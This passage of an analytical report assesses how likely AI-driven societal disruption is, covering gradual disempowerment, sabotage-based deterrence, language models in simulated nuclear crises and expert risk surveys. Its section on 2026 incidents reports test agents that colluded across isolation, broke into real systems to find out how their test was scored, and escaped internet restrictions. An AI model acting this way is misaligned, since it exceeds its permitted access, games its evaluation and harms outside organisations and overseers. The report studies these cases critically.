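- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and public patience. Covid-19 left Britain's health services with little spare capacity at its peaks.
- Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power have less reason to act.
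- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

Two harms that a government could cope with separately can overwhelm it when they occur together. Suppose a government can deal with 10 units of harm a year, and unemployment and cyberattacks each cause 6 units a year. Together they cause 12, so 2 go unaddressed. If each unaddressed unit reduces the next year's capacity by one, capacity falls to 8 in the second year, 4 in the third and zero in the fourth. A government that began with a capacity of 12 would have had no shortfall.

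Real harms can also offset each other. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, but he leaves such effects aside because he wants to describe how things could go badly wrong. His model is therefore a good reason to look for interactions, but it is little help in estimating how often they end in disaster. It is also a reason for officials to add up the demands that different disruptions would place on the same hospitals, police forces and budgets, because several soft disruptions at once could produce a moderate one.

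### Would the public stay passive?

In August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticised both *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's scenario in *Why do we need social singularity?*, mainly for treating the public as passive. He argues that the feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, whereas people who lose their jobs or freedoms organise, strike, vote and sometimes riot.

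Jedlička gives several precedents for workers resisting new technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the AI industry, and radicals who want to stop it.

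He also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls its companies more tightly. Personal relationships with AI could divide people further, because some may grow attached to AI companions while others resent systems that tell them what to do.

Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which people's expectation of advanced AI becomes strong enough to redirect its development. A warning about AI could then prove false because people acted on it. The social singularity could come before any technical breakthrough, so a society might go through an upheaval over advanced AI even if the AI never arrives.

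The critique is a strong objection to any claim that the slide would be smooth, but a weaker one to the underlying mechanism. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, arguing that AI could help governments predict and suppress it and that automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders. The Luddites are also an awkward example for the critics, since the British government defeated them with human soldiers and made machine-breaking a capital crime. British workers later gained considerable power through unions and the vote, but employers and governments still needed them then.

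A backlash is most likely to work early, while companies still need workers and governments still need their taxes. If it fails, it could speed up people's loss of influence. Jedlička accepts that suppressed unrest may strengthen the existing order for decades. If his argument is right, permanent disempowerment is less likely, but violent conflict along the way is more likely. In an early assessment of severity, a lack of protest is weak evidence that people still have influence, because they may be content or may have found that protest does nothing.

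### How a shift of power could lead to war

Escalation begins when a government fears that a rival is about to gain a permanent lead. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's attempt to build superintelligence threatens other states whether or not the rival keeps control of the AI. Losing control would endanger everyone, while keeping it could give the rival what they call a "strategic monopoly", enough power to dictate terms to every other country.

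A preventive attack can then look reasonable to a government that would rather have peace. Suppose it values its present position at 50 and life under a rival's permanent lead at 10, and expects an attack now to leave it with 30 after the costs of war. If it thinks the probability of a permanent lead is *q*, waiting is worth

10*q* + 50(1 − *q*) = 50 − 40*q*

This is less than 30 when *q* is above 50%, so the government attacks if it thinks a permanent lead is more likely than not. It could be wrong about the lead and still start the war. The rival might promise to share the benefits of its AI, which would make waiting more attractive. But both governments know the rival could break that promise once it was far ahead.

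Such fears have historical precedents. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. Governments can evidently tolerate a rival's dangerous new weapon, although they might find it harder if they believed the rival would soon be able to disarm them.

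AI could help locate the submarines and mobile missile launchers that states rely on to strike back after a nuclear attack. A government that expected to lose those weapons in an enemy's first strike would have a reason to use them early. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy's advisers had time for 43 hours of recorded meetings. A president with minutes to respond to an apparent attack would have to rely much more on warning systems.

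Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan) have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Under those commitments, AI can still influence the assessments and options that reach the person who decides. States also have a reason to automate more. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental research by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible if an automated system backs it, because people are then less able to call it off.

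### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose preventing war through fear of attack. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in a state of MAIM and only need to recognise it.

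Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps:

1. Spies collect information on a rival's AI projects.
2. Saboteurs secretly steal models, damage training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces physically attack those sites.
5. The conflict spreads to many data centres or to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

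Hendrycks and colleagues think the lower steps of the ladder would usually be enough, because data centres are easy to damage and hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders or hackers could still sabotage it. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states make the ladder clear to each other, build large data centres far from cities, allow inspections and keep advanced chips away from terrorists. They see the standoff as a temporary way to gain time for agreements on safer development.

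The comparison with nuclear deterrence has several weaknesses. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and states threaten to retaliate after it. Under MAIM, a state would have to attack first, over a training run it might barely be able to observe. AI also improves in many small steps, so two governments could honestly disagree about when a project had become intolerable. A data centre might also switch from serving ordinary customers to training a dangerous model from one week to the next.

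Sabotage may also do no more than delay a project. Engineers can restore a damaged model from a copy and repeat a training run, and an attack on the building doesn't erase what they know. A nuclear-armed state might treat even a limited attack on its project as an act of war.

Secrecy can also undermine deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but also recommend attacks that look like ordinary technical faults. An attack can't deter a government that mistakes it for a software bug. The government may also blame a real bug on its rival and retaliate.

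Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary pause, one alternative to MAIM, would fail because neither side could verify it, and that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. This is a fair point, but it makes MAIM depend on those inspections. Without them, the proposal is more convincing about the danger of the situation than about its stability. Successful sabotage might keep a shift of power from becoming permanent, but a misjudged attack could start the war that MAIM is meant to prevent.

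### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Three experiments published in 2026 tested how language models respond to nuclear crises. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action at the same time. The signal did not have to match the action, so they could bluff. They had 30 possible actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

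The models did not treat nuclear weapons as taboo, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than they made the opponent yield. No model conceded or withdrew, and under pressure they only reduced the level of violence.

Deadlines had a large effect. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. One model that had seemed passive became willing to launch strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise have lost at the deadline. A test without time pressure could therefore have been very misleading about how the model would behave in a crisis.

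The win rates are imprecise because they come from only 21 games. The models played against each other rather than advising people, and no real lives were at stake. Payne considers such simulations useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, used a much larger set of questions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied the country and the wording to turn these into 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to eight models five times and collected 380,560 responses.

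In the escalation scenarios, models had to recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of nuclear answers ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its responses, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

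The answers were unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the prompt added that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

Jensen and colleagues did not intend the multiple-choice format to resemble real use, and the questions have no correct answers. Different recommendations for North Korea and France might even be sensible, since their situations differ. The disagreement between identical runs is harder to excuse, because an officer who asked a model once could not tell that it might recommend something else if asked again.

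The third experiment varied only the language. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models took the side of a fictional country, Alpha, in a dispute with Beta over a resource called "oranium". They chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English.

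Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them destroyed Beta and won the game. A high launch rate in that game would therefore be poor evidence about a crisis where the other side could retaliate. The difference between languages is still informative because the situation was otherwise the same. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, yet all nine took part once the experimenters presented the decision as an academic game. Refusals in a safety test may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would behave inside military planning software.

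A military adviser should therefore not treat a model's single answer as a settled assessment, though this is hardest to remember when there is no time to ask again. People would still have to act on the advice, so this evidence does not show that AI would start a war.

### Many dangers at once

*Catastrophe through Chaos*, an early 2025 essay by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, describes a scenario that combines slow pressure with sudden escalation. Hobbhahn expects that AI will be controllable enough for companies and governments to rely on it, but that nobody will know how to control superintelligence reliably. In his scenario, the step from such AI to superintelligence takes between six months and three years. At least three companies are within six months of each other, so none feels able to stop.

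During this period, five dangers grow at the same time: war between states, misuse of AI by a state or malicious group, a company seizing power, a country seizing power, and AI that nobody controls. Each decision is understandable given the pressure people are under, and everyone blames somebody else. Eventually one of the five dangers causes an irreversible catastrophe.

A world with no single overwhelming danger can still be very dangerous. If each of the five dangers had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. In practice, the chances would not be independent. A war might make misuse more likely, but it could also destroy the data centres that a company needed to seize power.

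Hobbhahn finds his own scenario unsatisfying because it offers no obvious place to intervene. The scenario is also hard to disprove, since almost any disaster would fit it, but its assumptions are easier to check. They include no major regulation of the leading models, weak safeguards at the companies, and a public that dislikes AI but does not make it a central election issue. He thinks AI will change so many things at once that people's anger will have no clear target. Explaining a weak public response this way is better than leaving the public out of the scenario, though a single shocking accident could give that anger a target.

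He presents this as his median scenario for a catastrophe, not for the future in general, and thinks AI development could plausibly go very well.

### From lost jobs to lost control of government

The following case shows how the results of the classification's four tests (reach, function, power and reversal) could change at different times. The same events take place in all the large economies, and the dates and figures are hypothetical.

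| Year | What happens | Test that changes | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Employers stop hiring beginners for office work. Unemployment rises from 5% to 7%. | None | Soft |
| 2031 | AI does most remote work, and unemployment reaches 15%. Governments borrow to pay benefits. | Reach: most families now have a member who has lost work or income | Soft, under strain |
| 2033 | Governments can't borrow enough. Benefits arrive months late, and hospitals close wards. | Function: institutions no longer absorb the damage | Moderate |
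| 2035 | Governments tax AI companies and pay them to run benefits, tax collection and policing. Services recover, but ministers can't reject the companies' terms. | Function: services work again. Power: the companies now decide | Moderate |
| 2038 | Voters elect parties that promise to replace the AI systems. After months of missed payments, the new governments give up. | None: people could still reverse the change, but at great cost | Moderate, near the upper edge |
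| 2045 | AI systems also run the power grids, food distribution and armed forces. The companies can no longer overrule them, and few people know how to do the work. | Reversal: people have no realistic way back | Hard |

The function test produces its most reassuring result in 2035, just as power is changing hands. Someone who looked only at waiting times and crime figures would conclude that the crisis was over. The failed attempt in 2038 is much more informative because it shows roughly what recovery would require, at a time when recovery is still possible.

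People would lose their last realistic chance of recovery sometime between 2038 and 2045, and they might not notice. Even in 2045, the AI systems might break down and give people another chance to recover.

Jedlička's objection applies mainly to the early stages. Large protests would be unsurprising in 2031, with unemployment at 15%, and governments would still depend on income tax and human police. Protesters might win limits on automation or public ownership of AI companies, and the disruption might never become moderate. If governments instead used AI to crush the protests, the result of the power test would change four years earlier than in the table.

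The case could also turn violent at almost any stage. If only one country tried to remove its AI systems in 2038, its armed forces might become much weaker than its neighbours'. Its government might then abandon the attempt, or attack a rival's data centres while it still could.

### What could stop the movement

Spare capacity matters most in the years before 2033. Governments could build up unemployment funds, keep unused hospital beds and train more people than they need to run essential services by hand. These measures look wasteful when there is no crisis, so they are easy to cut from budgets. But they help against almost any of the harms that Bales describes, a considerable advantage when nobody knows which will come first.

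Elections can stop a milder disruption from becoming severe only if the winners can change the systems that run the government. The voters of 2038 replace their governments but not those systems. It would help to require by law that every public AI contract include a tested way of returning the work to officials or moving it to another supplier. Kulveit and colleagues are unsure whether direct democracy would serve people better, because it would make the state more vulnerable to anyone who could manipulate public opinion. They suggest making democratic procedures faster and more representative, and developing AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests.

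Crisis channels between states reduce the danger of accidental war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's main messages, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. A similar channel for AI would let a government explain that an uncontrolled system had carried out a cyberattack, or ask whether a failed training run was sabotage. Each side would still have to believe what the other said. Payne's games escalated even though they included public signals, partly because the players could say one thing and do another. A channel is therefore much more useful if inspectors can check some of the claims made over it.

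All of these measures are easier with more time. Most democracies hold national elections every four or five years, so Hobbhahn's transition of six months to three years could begin and end before voters had a chance to choose a government on the issue. A slower transition would give voters at least one election and officials time to train staff and build reserves.

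## The evidence on how likely each class is

Researchers have asked about outcomes such as a million deaths, the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or extinction, but no survey has asked experts how likely soft, moderate and hard disruption are. Each of these outcomes overlaps with one or more of the three classes, so the published percentages need some adjustment before they can be used to estimate how likely each class is.

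### The MIT and Queensland study

The most detailed figures come from a study by Saeri and colleagues at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no role in the analysis.

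Experts rated only the risks they knew about, once under each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments take no additional measures against AI risks, while under "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table lists the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
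|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached 10%. With mitigations, only five did: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

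The mitigation figures are hard to interpret because the experts weren't told which measures to assume, so each may have imagined different ones. The large fall for competitive dynamics also follows partly from the question itself, because companies and governments that make sensible efforts to reduce risk are, almost by definition, no longer racing recklessly.

Saeri and colleagues add that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. The guidelines they cite for this include rules for American dams, but what counts as a dam failure is much clearer than what counts as an AI catastrophe.

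#### A hundred billion dollars is enough

MIT FutureTech asked experts how likely each level of harm was over five years, without specifying whether the losses had to come from a single event. The most severe kind of harm determined the level, so an expert who expected a risk to cost $100 billion and kill nobody had to rate it catastrophic.

Ordinary crime comes close to that threshold. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. At that rate, losses would total about $105 billion over five years. AI causes only some of these losses, but the figure also excludes other countries and victims who didn't report. A soft disruption could therefore count as catastrophic even if it were a persistent problem that banks, insurers and the police absorb. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when a pilot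 showed that some risks already did more damage than that every year.

The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities therefore can't be the chance of a hard disruption. If a tenth of it represented irreversible outcomes, the chance of hard disruption from that risk would be about 2%, and if a hundredth did, it would be about 0.2%. Nothing in the survey indicates which figure is more accurate.

Combining the risks as if they were independent would also be wrong. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸). But a single cyberattack could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics at once. If the risks overlapped completely, the combined chance would be no higher than the chance of the most likely one. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer one.

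### Forecasts of mass death and extinction

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about much worse outcomes in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Counting all causes, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Rose Hadshar and the institute have also published the tournament's estimates for AI alone.

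In 2023, the institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to debate. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the outcome.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026 to questions about two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

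AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed a different population. Its 2023 survey reached 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

| Survey | Outcome | Median estimate | Class it could fall in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 panel | One AI event kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion, by 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% | Soft or moderate, rarely hard |
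| 2026 panel, rapid AI progress | Two of eight large democracies become authoritarian, by 2040 | Experts about 25% | Moderate |
| 2026 panel | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | Experts 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) | Moderate or hard |
| 2022 tournament | The same, by 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2% | Moderate or hard |
| 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction, by 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.4% | Hard |
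| 2023 collaboration | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse, by 2100 | Concerned 20%, sceptics 0.12% | Hard |
| AI Impacts 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date | 5% | Hard |

The first row is the most useful check on the MIT figures because both surveys use a $100 billion threshold. The panel thought that such an event, if it happened by 2050, had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives about 16% for experts (0.62 × 0.25). The MIT experts gave a higher probability to dangerous capabilities alone, over a slightly shorter period and with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. This may be partly because the panel had to imagine a definite event, while the MIT scale also counts slow damage to rights, privacy and democracy. The MIT experts may also be more worried.

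The gap is wider for forecasts that exclude financial losses. The tournament's experts gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe killing 10% of humanity by 2030, and its superforecasters gave 0.01%. The MIT figure for dangerous capabilities is more than 60 times the experts' estimate.

The deaths of 800 million people would not necessarily be a hard disruption, since the more than seven billion survivors might rebuild. The 2023 collaboration provides some evidence that forecasters distinguish between mass death and hard disruption. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, but only a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. The sceptics gave 1% and 0.12%. Both groups apparently thought that people might recover from some disasters that killed more than 60% of humanity.

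The collaboration counted a future as collapse only if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably under permanent AI rule is a hard disruption, but it would not meet this definition. The low estimates in the table therefore cover only extinction or such a collapse, and some of the people who gave them may still consider a permanent loss of control quite likely.

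Among these surveys' results, the panel's forecast about democracy comes closest to measuring a moderate disruption. Two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected that number to stay about the same until 2040. With rapid AI progress, the forecast chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian rose to about 25%, and the chance of three or more was 5%. Some forecasters reasoned that AI would improve surveillance and censorship. The forecast is at best a rough guide to the likelihood of moderate disruption, because voters could reverse some of these changes and AI would not be their only cause.

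### Wording, time and the choice of respondents

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the answers. AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the median was 5%. It asked others how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, and the median was 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more probable. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

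Researchers in the same survey gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is largely a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap is very hard to justify. It also means that anyone can make AI seem imminent or remote by choosing which date to quote.

The estimates depend just as much on the time horizon. The concerned group's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times the sceptical group's. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and included major population declines and very low well-being as well as extinction, the concerned group's median was about 40% and the sceptical group's about 30%. Much of the disagreement is evidently about when things might go badly wrong. A hard disruption in 2300 would be just as severe as one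 this century, but people would have far more time to prevent it.

The surveys also recruited respondents differently. Saeri and colleagues invited experts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, and let other experts volunteer. Of the 826 people invited directly or through nominations, 20% completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be unusually worried, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. The number of raters ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations. AI Impacts had a response rate of about 15%, and its respondents were chosen for having published machine learning research, so they are not necessarily experts on societal collapse.

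How the estimates are averaged can matter more than all of this. Suppose nine experts put a risk at 2% and a tenth puts it at 90%. The median is 2%, but the mean is 10.8%. Saeri and colleagues report means, and the Forecasting Research Institute mostly reports medians. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean estimate for extinction or disempowerment was roughly three times the median.

### Three views of superintelligence

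Better surveys would not remove the disagreement, because much of it concerns what AI will be able to do. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, sort expert statements into three "doctrines":

- Dominance: someone will soon build superintelligence and control it, and will gain enough military and economic power to subdue everyone else.
- Extinction: someone will soon build superintelligence, and humanity will lose control of it and then die out or lose its power permanently.
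- Replacement: AI will take over many or nearly all human jobs, but states, markets and human control will survive.

Replacement would produce a soft or moderate disruption. Dominance would start as a moderate disruption and become a hard one if nobody could ever dislodge the winner. Extinction is a hard disruption by definition.

People who expect dominance and people who expect extinction largely agree about the pace of progress. Both groups expect AI to automate AI research, which could make even a small lead permanent. They also agree that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would outwit any attempt to restrain it. They disagree about whether researchers will learn to control such a system before someone builds it. Most people who expect replacement doubt that superintelligence is near, often because they think current methods will not produce it without new scientific breakthroughs.

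A simple calculation, with invented numbers, illustrates how much depends on each question. Suppose there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2050, a 20% chance that people lose control of it permanently, and, if they keep control, a 25% chance that whoever controls it rules permanently. The chance of hard disruption by these two routes is

0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 20%

Someone who puts superintelligence at 5% but accepts the other numbers gets 2%. Keeping superintelligence at 50% but trusting engineers enough to put loss of control at 2% still gives about 13%. Solving the control problem removes less of the danger than one might expect, because the risk of human despotism remains.

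Some of these questions are also easier to study than others. New evidence about the pace of AI progress arrives every month. Researchers can partly test whether AI systems can be controlled, though only on systems weaker than the ones that worry them, and nobody can test whether a regime would last forever.

Amadori and colleagues collected public statements for their classification but did not count how many experts hold each view. They work for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and for the AI company Conjecture, so they have a stake in how the debate looks. Their categories also fit individual statements better than they fit people. They use essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to illustrate replacement, though both men predict very fast progress. They also list estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which range from 0% for the computer scientist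 Yann LeCun to more than 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Amodei's estimate of 10–25% is hard to compare with the others because it includes deliberate misuse.

### AI agents that broke into real systems

The debate has had some actual cases to draw on since 2026. The best documented is the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026 by OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI established four days later that its agents had probably been responsible.

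METR investigated independently and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the test was scored.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. According to Anadolu Agency, malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported a fourth incident, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training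 and testing of its most capable models with access to tools.

The reported harm falls at the bottom of the soft class, if it belongs on the scale at all. The break-ins affected a small number of organisations, people stopped them, and ordinary investigators worked out what had happened. They would probably count as deviations on Apollo's scale.

The behaviour should be assessed separately from its result, because a mild result may depend a lot on luck. None of the five break-ins (the Hugging Face case and Anthropic's four) caused a disaster. But even if 45% of such break-ins were disastrous, there would be a 5% chance of five harmless ones in a row (0.55⁵), so the record rules out very little. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% end in disaster would take about 300 cases, all harmless, assuming the agents became no more capable in the meantime.

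OpenAI took about a week to connect the attack to its own agents, and the victim went public first. This delay is more worrying than the damage, because an attack on a hospital network or a payment system could do a great deal of harm in a week. The agents also didn't need a hostile purpose, as curiosity about a score, or something that functioned like curiosity, was apparently enough.

However, the agents were taking tests that required them to attack computers, so AI probably breaks into computers less often in ordinary work than these incidents suggest. None of the agents is known to have kept itself running after its developer tried to stop it. The incidents therefore make moderate disruption through cyberattacks noticeably more credible, but they add much less to the case for hard disruption.

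Most of these facts also come from the companies. They are easier to believe because they embarrass the companies that reported them, but nobody outside them knows how many incidents went unreported or undetected.

### Why all the estimates are weak

#### No record of past cases

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts of AI risk do not know the probabilities and cannot list everything that might go wrong. By contrast, a regulator who worries that a new drug may damage the liver knows what liver damage looks like and can count the patients who have it. People also tend to assume that the worst future event will resemble the worst past one, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem.

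The absence of past catastrophes is weak evidence of safety because the most capable systems have existed for only a few months and have had little time to cause one.

#### Vivid stories seem more likely than they are

Added details make a story less probable, just as the added steps do in *AI 2027*. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack leaves some European country without power for a week by 2035. A writer then adds that criminals did it and not a state (50%), that they used an open-weight model (60%), and that it happened in winter (25%). The probability of the whole story is

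0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.375%

The detailed version is about 13 times less likely than the bare one, but many readers would find it more convincing because they can picture the criminals and the freezing flats. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this error in 1983. Their subjects thought a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake was more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

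It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of concluding that a whole class is improbable because each published scenario in it is. There may be dozens of other ways for the same country to lose its power, and their probabilities could add up to the original 5%.

#### Interests

AI developers have reasons both to exaggerate risks and to play them down. A frightening system sounds valuable to investors, and strict rules may burden smaller rivals more. But admitting harm can bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Vague warnings about the future therefore deserve less weight than a company's specific reports of its own failures. Developers' staff had little direct influence on the MIT averages, since only 4% of the participants who named their type of employer worked at a frontier AI company.

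#### Experts have underestimated progress

The 2022 tournament included short-term questions whose answers are now known. Language models did much better than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters were further off than the experts. However, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate across 38 resolved questions on all subjects. The experts' better forecasts about language models are therefore not strong evidence that their higher estimates of extinction are also nearer the truth.

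More recent forecasts have had the same problem. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked its panel in April and May to predict the longest software task the best AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The figure was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

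This record is a good reason to give more weight to the panel's forecasts for rapid progress, but it is hard to say how much more. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the panel never directly estimated the probability of rapid progress. Panellists instead predicted what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description of 2030. The institute at first reported these answers as probabilities but has since corrected the wording.

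The overall risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 depends on the missing probability of rapid progress. If we ignore the panel's intermediate scenario, a 20% chance of rapid progress would put the risk at 3.6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%), and a 60% chance would put it at 6.8%.

Higher test scores do not necessarily lead to more harm. A forecaster could badly misjudge how soon AI would pass a mathematics test and still be right that hospitals, armies and voters would have time to adapt.

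### Pricing imagined disasters

*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to make better use of scenarios when there are no past cases. Its model is American terrorism insurance. For 2024, a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive bomb in Atlanta. The description gave the street corner, the hour and the wind direction, and insurers had to work out the property damage, business interruption and workers' medical claims. No such attack had ever happened, but the detail let insurers calculate what one would cost.

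Carpenter and colleagues want institutions to do this regularly for AI, in three steps:

1. One team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, including what causes them and what might limit the damage.
2. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how often each would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Decision-makers combine the results into a range of possible losses, and the first team starts again with what everyone has learned.

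The first two steps are separate because a person who has spent months on a scenario is a poor judge of its probability. The underwriters would also have to estimate the probability of the winter, the criminals and the open-weight model one by one, which is a good way to avoid the error in the blackout example.

The simplest version of the mathematics treats catastrophes as random events that arrive at a steady average rate. The average loss is then

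average loss per year = events per year × average loss per event

Suppose underwriters expect one kind of outage every 50 years, costing $40 billion, and a worldwide financial collapse every 1,000 years, costing $5 trillion. The outage costs an average of $0.8 billion a year and the collapse $5 billion. A government that prepared only for the more frequent event would neglect the one that contributes about six times as much to expected losses. Carpenter and colleagues want decision-makers to see the whole distribution because an average doesn't show whether losses come from frequent, smaller events or rare, catastrophic ones.

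The proposal is sensible, and it could reduce panic as well as complacency, because underwriters would set a low price for an implausible scenario. Its support so far comes mainly from a simple mathematical model, which leaves out the ways one disaster can make the next more likely. Underwriters would have no claims data for AI catastrophes either, so their figures might look more precise than they are.

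Like other monetary measures, the method would probably work best for soft and moderate disruptions. For hard disruption, the first step may be more useful than the second, because a detailed story at least shows people what to watch for.

### Signs to watch

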